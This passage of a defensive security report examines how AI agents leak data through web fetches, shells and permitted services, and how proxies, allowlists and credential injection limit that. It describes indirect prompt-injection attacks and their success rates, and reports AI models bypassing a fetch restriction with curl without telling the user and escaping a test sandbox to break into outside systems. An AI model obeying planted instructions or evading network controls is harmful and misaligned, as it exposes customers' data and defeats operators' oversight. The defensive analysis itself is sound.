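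Customers can be affected without adding an MCP server, because GitHub configures some by default. The recommended list includes download sites for the web browsers that the Playwright MCP server operates. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers, so any limit on which pages those browsers open has to come from the server's own settings or another control.

Other coding agents tie their network limits to the shell. Bolin described this for Codex in January, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents Claude Code's network isolation as a feature of its "sandboxed bash tool". A buyer should therefore ask which processes a product's network limits cover.

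If the shop had a firewall like Copilot's as well as its MCP filter, the firewall could block the refund script and the filter could hold the refund call. But neither would check the request that the tool server sends to the payment company.

### The dispute over where to enforce

Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that MCP is the right place for checks. Every tool invocation uses the same protocol method, so one gateway can check them all, even if a company changes its agent software. Son also objects to safety libraries that run inside the agent's process, because the agent's code can skip or alter them. He puts his gateway in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where the agent can't change it.

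The argument is sound for tools that the agent calls through MCP, but it covers everything an agent does only if the agent has no other way to act. Son tries to ensure this with a purpose-built operating system, Anima OS, in which agents run in a sandbox and can reach the rest of the system only through 18 functions. The gateway also checks file and network functions that don't use MCP, so Son's own design doesn't rely on MCP as its only checkpoint.

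Even in this system, some routes remained open. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through the gateway. Son withdrew that claim in July 2026 after a new count found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through it. Ten of the others needed no check because they only read basic information or touched no protected resource. The remaining six reached resources without a check, including functions named `fetch` and `send_msg`, and Son plans to close them. An ordinary machine with a shell has many more routes, and its owner is less likely to have listed them.

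A shop could offer the shell itself as an MCP tool, so that every command passes through the filter. The filter would then have the text of each command but would still have to predict its effect. Son's gateway uses a language model to make that prediction. In one test, it allowed a command that hid every file in a website's directory, because the command looked like routine renaming.

Fishner would put the checks on the network instead, where they apply to a request whichever program sent it. He adds that agents leave MCP most often when something goes wrong. If a tool server is down or refuses a request, the agent tries the shell, so its requests bypass the MCP gateway when the risk is highest. This is plausible, since Anthropic's documentation describes Claude trying a different approach after a denied call. But Fishner gives no figures for how often agents do this or for how much of their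 traffic uses MCP, and no evidence that these workarounds cause more incidents than tool calls do. He acknowledges that OneCLI has an interest in the argument, and suggests that readers run its proxy for a day to measure their own ratio of MCP to other traffic.

That test could produce the wrong result. Fishner says MCP traffic is "HTTP underneath", which is true of remote tool servers but not of local ones, whose messages never cross the network. The proxy's log would omit calls to local servers, which could make MCP's share look too small. The proxy also would not receive the requests that another company's tool server sends onward.

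The closest independent figures come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), which collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. The logs contain 1,996,558 tool calls, more than 45% of which were shell commands. The table gives the categories most relevant to network access.

| Type of tool call | Number | Share of all calls |
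|---|---|---|
| Git and GitHub commands | 208,746 | 10.5% |
| Build tools, package managers and language interpreters | 117,014 | 5.9% |
| Network commands, such as `curl` and `ssh` | 31,556 | 1.6% |
| MCP tools that users installed | 27,327 | 1.4% |
| Built-in web fetch and search | 6,979 | 0.3% |

Network commands and built-in web tools accounted for 38,535 calls, about 40% more than MCP. Some of the Git commands, package installations and scripts must have used the network too, but the table doesn't show how many.

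These are counts of calls, so they don't measure MCP's share of traffic. Reading or editing a local file is a tool call that sends nothing to an outside service, while one package installation can open many connections. A developer may use `curl` to test a website on the same machine, and some MCP tools work only with local files. The sample is also unusual, since about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code and about 16% came from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. A customer-service agent without a shell might make nearly all its requests through MCP.

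Li and colleagues captured 276,417 network flows, but they labelled them by task and step, not by whether they came from an MCP call. Nobody appears to have independently measured how much agent traffic bypasses MCP. Fishner's claim that gateways miss "most" of what an agent does is probably right for coding agents like those in SWE-chat if it refers to actions, but it is unproven if it refers to network traffic.

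The shop can decide without that figure. Its support agent has a shell and a web-fetch tool, so even if the agent rarely uses them, the condition Son's argument depends on doesn't hold.

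## How a fetched web page can make an agent send data out

The shop's web-fetch tool adds text from outside the company to the model's input, and it sends requests to addresses the model chooses. Together, these functions can let someone who writes a web page get private data without breaking into any of the shop's systems.

### From page text to web request

Suppose a customer asks the support agent whether a forum page about faulty kettles applies to her order. The agent looks up the order, which includes her home address, and fetches the page. Its software puts the page's text into the model's input beside her question and her order details. An attacker has added a passage to the page saying that sending those details to a certain site is a normal part of the job. If the model follows it, the agent makes another web request, to an address on that site that contains the customer's details,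 and the site's owner can read them in the server's log. The agent then answers the question about the kettle, perhaps correctly, and the customer sees nothing unusual.

The user may never see the planted text. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, focuses on assistants that automatically preview any link in a conversation. Such an assistant adds the page's title and description to the model's input, even if the user only mentioned the link. An attacker can write instructions in the description, which browsers don't normally display.

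Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. The agent is allowed to read the shop's order records, which the attacker can't, and to open web pages. Each action passes the ordinary permission and identity checks. In the traditional problem, the program is unclear about whom it is serving. Lan and colleagues point out that the agent here is serving the right person but can't reliably tell that person's wishes from text on the page.

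*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) lists three things the attack needs: private data in the model's input, the ability to read untrusted content, and the ability to act on the outside world. The shop's agent has all three. It could hardly do its job without customers' messages and order records, so the shop has the most room to limit where the agent can send data.

The attacker can also get data out through the link previews described earlier, which need no outgoing request from the agent. PromptArmor, a security company, reports that the OpenClaw agent is exposed to this by default when people use it through Telegram.

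### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues built a test agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and ran everything on local machines with invented secrets. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction to send a secret to a server the researchers controlled.

The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, its hidden description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. In half the runs, the instruction was to send the whole secret in one request, and in the other half it was to split the secret into four pieces and send them separately. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

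The collection server received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. The server received no requests in 120 control runs with benign pages. The instruction's position made little difference when the agent went directly to the page and sent the secret whole. In those runs, the attack worked every time when the instruction was in the title, body or link text, and 29 times out of 30 when it was in the description.

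The researchers compared the defences in only one configuration, with the instruction in the body, direct delivery and an unsplit secret. They ran each defence 30 times. The hardened prompt added a rule to the model's standing instructions that web content is data and never commands. The delimiters marked the page's text as untrusted.

| Defence | Agent tried to send | Request reached the attacker |
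|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious-address filter | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter (blocks random-looking values) | 0% | 0% |

### Which conclusions survive

The 88.1% figure is a poor guide to the risk in a real product. The researchers placed the secret directly in the model's input, gave the model few other instructions and told it exactly how to call the web tool. They acknowledge that this favoured the attacker. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple attacks and a real attacker could write better ones. Both points are reasonable, so the rate in a real product could be higher or lower, and the study can't show which.

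The figure also counts any contact with the attacker's server, even if the request carried none of the secret. This matters little for unsplit secrets, because 96.7% of those runs sent sensitive data in the first request. For split secrets, 77% of runs contacted the server, but only 26.3% sent any piece of the secret in the first request. The paper defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but doesn't report it, so readers can't tell how often an attacker could have rebuilt a split secret. The paper's worked example cuts a 20-character key into four pieces of four characters, which leaves out the last four.

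Another measure, Leak@k, is the share of runs in which any piece of the secret appears within the first *k* requests. A run that leaks a piece in the first request has also leaked one within the first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. For split secrets, however, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. At least one of these figures is wrong, or the researchers calculated something other than what they defined.

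This undermines the claim that splitting a secret makes the theft harder to spot. The researchers base that claim on a 73% fall in Leak@1, from 0.967 to 0.263. But they count even a single piece as a leak, so a split attack that worked would score about as high as an unsplit one. The fall may instead mean that the model often failed to carry out the more complicated instruction. They also didn't test split secrets against the keyword and entropy filters, so their statement that splitting bypasses simple data-loss prevention is plausible but untested.

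The results for those filters don't make sense either. The researchers say the keyword filter triggered in only 23.3% of runs because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. If so, the altered secrets should have got past the filter and reached the server, yet the table shows that none did. With the entropy filter, the agent stopped trying to send anything. The researchers suggest the model avoided random-looking values while the filter was active, but the filter checked each request only after the model had written it, and the described set-up gave the model no information about the filter. The paper's sample key also falls below the filter's threshold, so the filter would have let it through. An unreported change between the tests or a counting error seems more likely, and defenders shouldn't rely on either result.

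The test of the suspicious-address filter was easy because the address in the paper's own example attack contains one of the words the filter blocks.

The allowlist result is better supported. The agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and the allowlist stopped it each time. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly off the list. They note that a real attacker might use a compromised site on the list, or a permitted site that redirects elsewhere. The allowlist check ran when the agent's software executed the web tool, although the researchers call it a network-layer defence, so a script started from a shell could have avoided it.

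The prompt results are also believable, within limits. The hardened prompt failed in 20 of 30 runs and the combination with delimiters failed in 17, a difference too small to show that the delimiters helped. In Uppala's tests of written tool rules, described earlier, instructions also reduced forbidden calls but did not reliably prevent them.

The control runs support the claim that the planted text caused the requests. The researchers also call outbound traffic a low-noise signal, but the control runs don't show that a defender could easily spot these requests. The benign pages gave the agent no reason to contact the collection server, and the researchers knew which server to watch. A company wouldn't know the attacker's address in advance and would have to pick it out from the legitimate sites its agents visit.

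The study shows that a small model can often follow instructions in a web page, that its answer usually doesn't reveal that it did so, and that a written warning isn't enough to stop it. The study doesn't establish how well split secrets or content filters work.

### The same model in a different test

Rahman and Kim tested qwen2.5:7b again in August 2026 and got a much lower figure. The model leaked the secret in 10.0% of trials across ten plainly worded types of attack. When they reworded the request so that sending the secret looked like routine data handling, the rate rose to 62.5%. The same change raised the rate for OpenAI's older gpt-4o from 0% to 40.0%.

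Rahman and Kim's agent could take only one action per trial, and its instructions included a policy against disclosing the secret. They counted a leak only when the secret itself was sent out or appeared in the reply. Any of these differences could help explain the gap between their 10.0% and the 88.1% in *Silent Egress*. The policy may not explain much, since removing it from gpt-4o's instructions left the leak rate for plain attacks at 0% and raised the rate for reworded ones only from 31.9% to 38.1%. But they didn't repeat that comparison with qwen2.5:7b.

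Wording mattered a great deal, as five paraphrases of one attack on gpt-4o had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance of success, but this estimate is rough because they tested only five paraphrases, ten times each. They also wrote 13 attack pages from scratch, none of which succeeded in 130 trials, so adapting a page that already works seems much easier than inventing one.

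The effectiveness of prompt-based defences also depended on their wording. A policy that forbade sending the secret "in any form" reduced gpt-4o's leak rate from 31.9% to 0%, but the rate was 48.8% with a version that named specific behaviours and omitted that phrase. SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials.

Rahman and Kim got 0% by dividing the agent into a part that planned the tool calls without seeing the page and a part that read the page without having the secret. The divided agent still produced a usable summary in nine out of ten ordinary trials, though a task in which the next step depends on the page would be harder to divide. Their allowlist also scored 0%, and they acknowledge that both results follow from the designs.

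### Frontier models

Newer measurements don't show that more capable models are generally more vulnerable. Lan and colleagues had suggested they might be, because such models follow instructions better and use tools more reliably.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's capability was only weakly linked to its resistance.

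Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which would help a real attacker considerably. However, these percentages are based on all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, 8,648 succeeded, or about 13%. The scenarios also covered many kinds of harm, such as marking an important email as read, so the percentages don't measure data theft alone.

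*IterInject (2026)* found that attacks succeed more often when an automated attacker rewrites its instructions after each failure. A benchmark's standard attacks almost never worked on the four open models in the study, but the automated attacker got agents to send out private data in 22.7% of cases with GLM and 89.8% with DeepSeek. With MiniMax, the agent retrieved the data in 75.0% of cases but sent it in only 44.5%.

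The lowest published attack success rates come from Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
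|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

Even a 0.2% attack success rate can matter to a company whose agent handles many conversations. If equally strong attacks reached the shop's agent 1,000 times, about two would succeed on average.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, gives results for agents that operate a web browser without extra safeguards. With extended thinking, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 in this test but beat it on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a buyer would need figures for the kind of agent it plans to run.

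Safeguards around the model also greatly reduce the attack success rate. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, improved safeguards cut the rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result presumably includes the safeguards, since the rate without them was 3.70%.

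Anthropic published these results about its own products, and comparable figures from its competitors are scarce. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI gave one score for connections to outside services, and Google gave none.

Outside researchers still find attacks that work. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger got the coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. The attack started with a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic told him the agent was working as designed. This is one person's result for one attack, so it doesn't contradict a low average on a benchmark. But code running on the user's machine can open its own connections, so a successful attack of this kind is more serious than a single leaked web address.

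### How OpenAI and Anthropic check links

Rahman and Kim also tried their attacks on the ChatGPT product, which leaked the secret in none of 48 trials. They don't know why it did better than gpt-4o on its own. They looked for the secret only in ChatGPT's reply. OpenAI has separately described how it checks outgoing links.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the agent may automatically open an address only if the company's web crawler has already found that exact address in public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. In the kettle example, the forum page would probably pass, but an address containing the customer's details would not. A courier's tracking link might also fail, because it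 is unique to one parcel.

OpenAI chose this method over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere. Strict lists also cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. The software can also check the list incorrectly. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a fault in Claude Code, since fixed, that let an attacker's domain pass as trusted if its name began with a trusted domain's name.

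OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human customer-service worker, who will sometimes be misled and therefore works under refund limits that other systems enforce. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but gives no overall rate. When the model doesn't refuse, a system called Safe Url tries to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If it detects this, it blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

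According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude can't fetch an address it constructs itself, only one already in the conversation, such as from the user or a search result. Anthropic warns that some risk of leaks remains.

An earlier version of this rule also let Claude follow links inside pages it had fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul used this to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site offered Claude a series of links, and Claude spelled out the information by choosing among them. None of the links contained the user's information when Claude received them. Anthropic fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages.

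OpenAI's check has a similar weakness. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an article on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker could assign meanings to pages that OpenAI's crawler already knows, so that the agent's choice of page would reveal a little information each time. Rehberger suggests caching each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would make long leaks harder but would still allow short ones. He also warns that a company may not apply a check everywhere, as when ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of this protection.

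OpenAI has since added an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outbound requests more strictly. According to the help text quoted by Willison (2026), the mode doesn't keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, and those instructions could still make an answer wrong.

A check inside a fetch tool also works only if the agent uses that tool. Anthropic's system card describes a near-final version of Opus 5 that couldn't open a site with its fetch tool, so it used `curl` despite clear instructions not to, and didn't tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and this case involved no attacker. But the shop's agent also has a shell, so a planted instruction could get it to bypass the check with `curl`.

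## Forcing traffic through a proxy and limiting its destinations

An egress proxy can apply one set of rules to fetch tools, shell commands and scripts, but only if their traffic has no other way out. Several products leave it to the customer to block other routes.

### A setting that programs can ignore

Operators usually point programs at a proxy with an environment variable, a named value that each program receives when it starts. If `HTTPS_PROXY` is set to the proxy's address, `curl` and many HTTP libraries connect to the payment company through the proxy instead of directly. Fishner shows OneCLI's set-up as little more than an installation command and a line that sets this variable, and claims that every process in the agent's environment is then "governed".

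The claim is too strong, because the operating system doesn't enforce the variable. Some libraries ignore it unless a developer turns on support, and a database client that doesn't use HTTP wouldn't normally read it. Any process can also clear the variable before making a request. Fishner admits this later, but argues that an agent gains nothing by doing so.

An agent might clear the variable without bad intent, because a request through the proxy failed and a direct one worked. The gap is another weakness in Fishner's day-long traffic count, because programs that ignore the variable leave no entries in the log.

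### Leaving no other route out

The stronger method is to restrict traffic below the agent, in the network or the operating system's kernel. NVIDIA's security team points out that a restriction in the operating system applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

A private network can force agents' traffic through a proxy. NanoClaw, a program that runs agents in containers (isolated environments with their own files and network connections) and uses OneCLI as its default proxy, offers this as an option. By default, its containers have normal internet access as well as the proxy setting. If the operator turns on "egress lockdown", NanoClaw puts the containers on an internal Docker network that has no route to the internet, and attaches the proxy to the same network. A script that ignores the proxy setting then fails to connect.

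Linux can also give a group of processes its own network namespace, with separate interfaces and routes. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends a namespace whose only route leads to the proxy.

Packet-redirect rules make the firewall send each outgoing connection to the proxy, whether or not the program asked for one. Programs that ignore `HTTPS_PROXY` keep working, and the proxy still checks their traffic. But these programs don't give the proxy a destination, so it has to read the server's name from the start of the TLS exchange. A program could put a permitted name there while connecting to a different address, so the proxy should look up the name itself and connect to the address it finds. The rules also have to handle UDP, which sends data without first setting up a connection, because the newest version of HTTP uses it. If the firewall blocks UDP, browsers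 fall back to an older version of HTTP.

On a single Linux computer, the kernel's firewall can distinguish programs by the user account they run under. Waldrep's *The Three-UID Containment Pattern for AI Agents on Linux* describes a three-account set-up of this kind for Pipelock, the open-source proxy he develops.

| Account | What runs under it | Direct internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person's own browser and terminal | Yes |
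| Proxy | Pipelock | Yes |
| Agent | The agent and whatever it starts | No, only connections within the machine |

The agent needs a third account, separate from the proxy's and the operator's. The proxy needs internet access, so if the agent shared its account, the firewall couldn't block the agent without also blocking the proxy. The agent can't share the operator's account either, because that account has normal internet access.

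Data can also leave through protocols other than HTTP. Docker's *Network policies* describes a sandbox that sends HTTP and HTTPS through a filtering proxy and blocks other outside connections, including raw TCP and UDP. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, an operator can allow a connection the work requires, such as SSH for logging in to other machines, by adding a rule for its destination.

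### Which programs the restriction covers

Waldrep's firewall rules also apply to programs the agent starts, because these run under the agent's account. They include the shell, any scripts and any local tool server that the MCP client launches as a subprocess. The rules don't restrict a tool server that someone started separately under the operator's account. The agent can still connect to such a server, because the rules allow connections within the machine. If the server fetches any address it receives, the agent can use it to bypass the rules.

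*Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends sending each tool server's traffic through the same proxy as the agent's, but with a shorter allowlist. GitHub's firewall for Copilot covers only what the agent starts through its shell, so restricting tool servers this way would need a second control. Neither control limits traffic from a tool server that another company hosts.

Programs on one machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, which are local channels that don't use the network. A program listening on one may have the internet access that the agent lacks. *Remote execution environment sandbox*, GitLab's documentation on isolating agents in automated jobs, describes a setting that opens all of these sockets. The setting is off by default, and GitLab advises using it only in trusted environments.

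The agent also must not be able to edit the restrictions. NVIDIA's team recommends blocking an agent from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are stored, and not letting a user approve an exception. The user would have to make the change by hand.

### Who holds the keys

The agent may still hold the shop's payment key even when every request goes through the proxy. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes a design in which the agent keeps the secrets but can reach the network only through a proxy. The proxy stores no secrets and scans whatever passes between it and the agent. Existing programs need few changes because they find their keys in the usual places. But if a planted instruction gets the agent to send the payment key to a stranger, the shop relies on the proxy's rules to stop it. The proxy also handles any key inside a request that it decrypts for scanning.

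With credential injection, the proxy stores the real key and adds it to outgoing requests, so the agent never has it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a version called outbound Workers. The operator writes a short function for a hostname. When code in the sandbox sends a request to that host, the function receives the request, puts the key in a header and forwards it. The function also receives the sandbox's identifier, so it can use a different key for each sandbox.

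Some programs won't start unless they find a key on disk. NanoClaw gives them a file containing the placeholder `onecli-managed`. The programs send the placeholder as their key, and the proxy replaces it with the real one.

This would not stop the shop's scripted refund. If the shop put a placeholder in the settings file, the script would read it and send the same POST for $500 through the proxy, the proxy would swap in the real key, and the payment company would pay. Fishner acknowledges in *What a Credential Vault Can and Can't Do for AI Agent Security* that OneCLI prevents the theft of keys but not their misuse. The shop could prevent the scripted refund by having the proxy add the refund key only to requests from the refund server's container and by letting the agent contact that server only through the MCP filter.

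Alternatively, a person could approve requests. With NanoClaw, an operator can require approval each time a request uses a particular key. The proxy holds the connection open while an administrator receives a message with buttons to approve or reject the request. If nobody answers in time, or no suitable administrator exists, the proxy refuses the request. The message may not contain enough information for a good decision, though. When the proxy has no structured summary, the administrator gets only the method, host and path. For the shop, that would be `POST api.payments.example/v1/refunds`, so the manager wouldn't see the refund amount.

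Another option is to give the agent a short-lived token. Cloudflare describes systems in which a program proves its identity in exchange for one. A thief then has less time to use the token, but Cloudflare notes that many services don't support the exchange. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model*, also from a vendor, objects that the agent still holds a token that works until it expires.

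Credential injection also concentrates risk in the proxy. The OneCLI proxy has access to every stored key, and Fishner acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the proxy's machine could read keys from memory while they're in use. According to OneCLI, the agent still has the proxy's address and an access token limited to that agent. Anyone who stole the token could use it from anywhere the proxy accepts connections, so the proxy should accept them only from the agents' network.

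### What an agent gains by going around the proxy

Fishner addresses the bypass problem with credential injection. If an agent clears `HTTPS_PROXY` and contacts GitHub directly, it can send only a placeholder credential, so GitHub rejects the request. Fishner concludes that the agent "just doesn't gain anything" by avoiding the proxy.

That is right about actions that need one of the shop's keys, since a script that connects directly to the payment company can't pay a refund without one. But it is wrong about data the agent has already read. In the kettle example, the attacker's server doesn't require a key, so a script can send it the customer's home address directly, and OneCLI won't log the request.

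Fishner's own list of limits contradicts the broader claim. Fishner writes that OneCLI can't intercept calls that skip the proxy and doesn't solve network isolation, and tells customers to add network policies in Docker or Kubernetes, or firewall rules on an ordinary machine. Under NanoClaw's default settings, which lack these restrictions, the proxy protects the keys, but the agent can read any file the user has shared with it and contact any site on the internet.

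DataRobot likewise says of its own kind of product that an agent with general network access can bypass the broker that holds the keys. NVIDIA's team lists network restrictions as mandatory and secret injection as only recommended. That order makes sense for the shop, since most of what a thief could take is customer data. The allowlist in *Silent Egress* stopped every attempt based on its destination, so it would have worked whether the request carried a key or a home address.

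### How an allowlist decides

When a program uses a proxy for HTTPS, it first sends the proxy the host and port to connect to. The proxy can refuse before the program sends any data to the destination. The HTTP method and path of the program's request come later, inside the encrypted connection, so the proxy can apply rules about them only if it decrypts the traffic.

Products interpret even a plain hostname differently. In GitHub's firewall, an entry for `payments.example` also permits `api.payments.example` and every other subdomain, while Docker's permits only that exact name unless the operator adds a wildcard entry for subdomains. An operator who copied a list from Docker to GitHub would permit more hosts than intended.

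GitHub also accepts full web addresses. An entry for `https://packages.example/project-1/` permits that path and anything below it, but not `/project-2` on the same host. The policy for NemoClaw, a sandbox described in NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, can restrict the port and the HTTP method as well as the host.

The shop could write rules like these, with a separate container for each program.

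| Program | Permitted request | Key the proxy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool server | POST to `/v1/refunds` at the payment company | Payment key |
| Reporting scripts | GET from `/v1/refunds` and below at the payment company | Payment key |
| Agent's shell and web-fetch tool | GET from the courier's tracking site | None |
| Agent's own software | POST to the model provider | Model key |

With these rules, the proxy would block the refund script's requests because the script runs in the agent's container, which isn't allowed to contact the payment company. If the agent ran code in the reporting container, it could read refund records but not create a refund.

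Cloudflare's basic example is a rule that permits only GET requests, with a function that logs and refuses every other method. Such a rule stops most changes to data, but it doesn't stop leaks. In the kettle example, a GET request is enough to send the customer's details out, so the shop also has to limit requests to hosts on the list.

Redirects need their own check. If the courier's site redirects the program to another address, the program normally makes a second request there. With forced routing, that request also goes through the proxy, which compares the new host with the list. A fetch tool that checks only the first address would miss the new host. Some proxies follow redirects themselves and return only the final page. They must check each new address before contacting it and remove any key they added for the previous host.

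Two customers could also follow the same instructions and get opposite results, depending on what happens to traffic that no rule matches. Docker now refuses such traffic by default. But accounts created before that became the default have a rule that allows everything, so their sandboxes can reach any destination that a deny rule doesn't name.

In a large company, more than one person may edit the list. GitLab lets an administrator choose whether individual projects can add domains. If they can't, GitLab still applies a project's list of blocked domains but ignores its list of allowed ones, so the project can make the policy stricter but not looser. This matters when the project's settings are in a file that the agent might edit.

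### Building the list from logged traffic

An operator who guesses an agent's destinations will usually forget some and permit others that it never uses. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends first running the agent on real tasks while the proxy records destinations but blocks nothing. The operator then turns the record into an allowlist and enforces it. The allowlist belongs in the same version-control system as the agent's code, so that a colleague reviews each addition.

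The proxy blocks nothing during the recording period, so it's best to use test data. The operator has to review the record instead of approving everything in it, because it may include a destination that came from a planted instruction. A few days of traffic will miss rare jobs, such as an annual tax report.

Once the allowlist is in force, operators can find missing destinations by checking which requests were blocked, and GitHub's warnings about these requests make this easier. NemoClaw lets an operator approve or refuse a new connection while the agent waits. NVIDIA's team would require approval every time an action breaks the sandbox's rules, because it considers an approval that carries over to later requests "not an adequate control".

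The sites an agent needs can also change during a job. Coding agents often download software packages at the start and then need few outside sites. *Egress Control for AI Agents* proposes allowing access to package sites only while the agent's environment is being built. With Cloudflare's product, the operator can change the rules in a running sandbox, allowing access to these sites during set-up and blocking it afterwards.

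Limiting destinations is hardest when an agent's job involves open-ended browsing. If customers send the shop links to forums and manufacturers' pages, no list of manageable length will cover them. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, faces the same range of needs in its test platform. By default, a task that runs as a single service gets no outside access, but staff can name the hosts a task needs or permit the whole internet with a wildcard. The shop could keep its main agent on a short list and use a separate agent, with no access to customer records, to read unfamiliar pages. This arrangement resembles the divided agent that Rahman and Kim tested and has the same drawback.

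### Data that leaves through a permitted service

An attacker doesn't always need his own server to receive stolen data. *Egress Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent can put the data in a comment, a chat message or a support ticket on a service that is on the allowlist. Such a request goes to a permitted host and often uses a permitted method and path, so the proxy also has to scan its content to catch the theft.

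The guide slightly overstates the danger by counting a note in the company's own customer database as a leak. The data stays inside the company unless the attacker can read the note. The risk is highest with services where outsiders can read what the agent writes, such as a public issue tracker, or where an attacker can open an account.

GitLab's recommended list illustrates the second problem. It has about 170 entries, most of them for software downloads, and is off by default. One entry is `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage areas that any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can rent. The list also permits GitHub's site for sharing text. GitLab warns that attackers could use these destinations to steal data. A company that needs only its own storage area can list that area's hostname instead of the wildcard.

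Credential injection helps a little here. The attacker might include his own key in the planted instruction so that the agent writes to his account on a permitted service. But Cloudflare's example function replaces whatever is in the key's header with the company's key, so the request would reach the company's account instead. This works only if the service takes its key from that header, and it doesn't help with services that accept anonymous uploads.

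### A permitted service brings its own reach

A permitted service may be able to contact destinations that the agent can't reach directly. A translation site, for example, may fetch any page whose address a user enters, as an ordinary feature. If the shop permits that site, its agent can send a request through it to almost anywhere, and the proxy's record shows only the translation site.

A flaw in an allowed service can have the same effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test had no direct internet access, but they could contact a service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, the models exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

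OpenAI ran the test on models with strong hacking skills and without its usual production safeguards, so a shop's support agent is much less likely to do this. But GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that any system that runs code behind an allowlist has the same structure. It recommends four countermeasures:

1. Block the parts of the service that an ordinary client never uses. A program that only downloads packages doesn't need the administrative functions or the function that renews access tokens.
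2. Limit where the service itself can connect. A package service needs to reach the package sites it copies from, not the whole internet.
3. Monitor the service. Its normal traffic is repetitive, with short connections and small downloads, so long connections, large uploads and calls to administrative functions should raise an alert.
4. Treat any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were open to the internet, and secure it accordingly.

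The second measure seems the most valuable, because it still works when someone finds a flaw the operator didn't know about. Blocking functions is less dependable. Days before the break-in, OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable, but the models found another flaw.

OpenAI says it is now limiting indirect paths through shared services as well as direct connections. Its riskiest tests may access the web only when they need to, and only through a service that supplies cached content. OpenAI also plans two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster, so that a failure in the first doesn't open the second. This is the company's own account of its repairs, and it includes no test results.

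### Name lookups

Before a program connects to `courier.example`, it usually has to look up that name's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the query to a resolver, which may forward it until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore learn which names people have looked up. If an agent includes private data in a name under an attacker's domain, the lookup can deliver that data to the attacker even if the firewall blocks every later connection.

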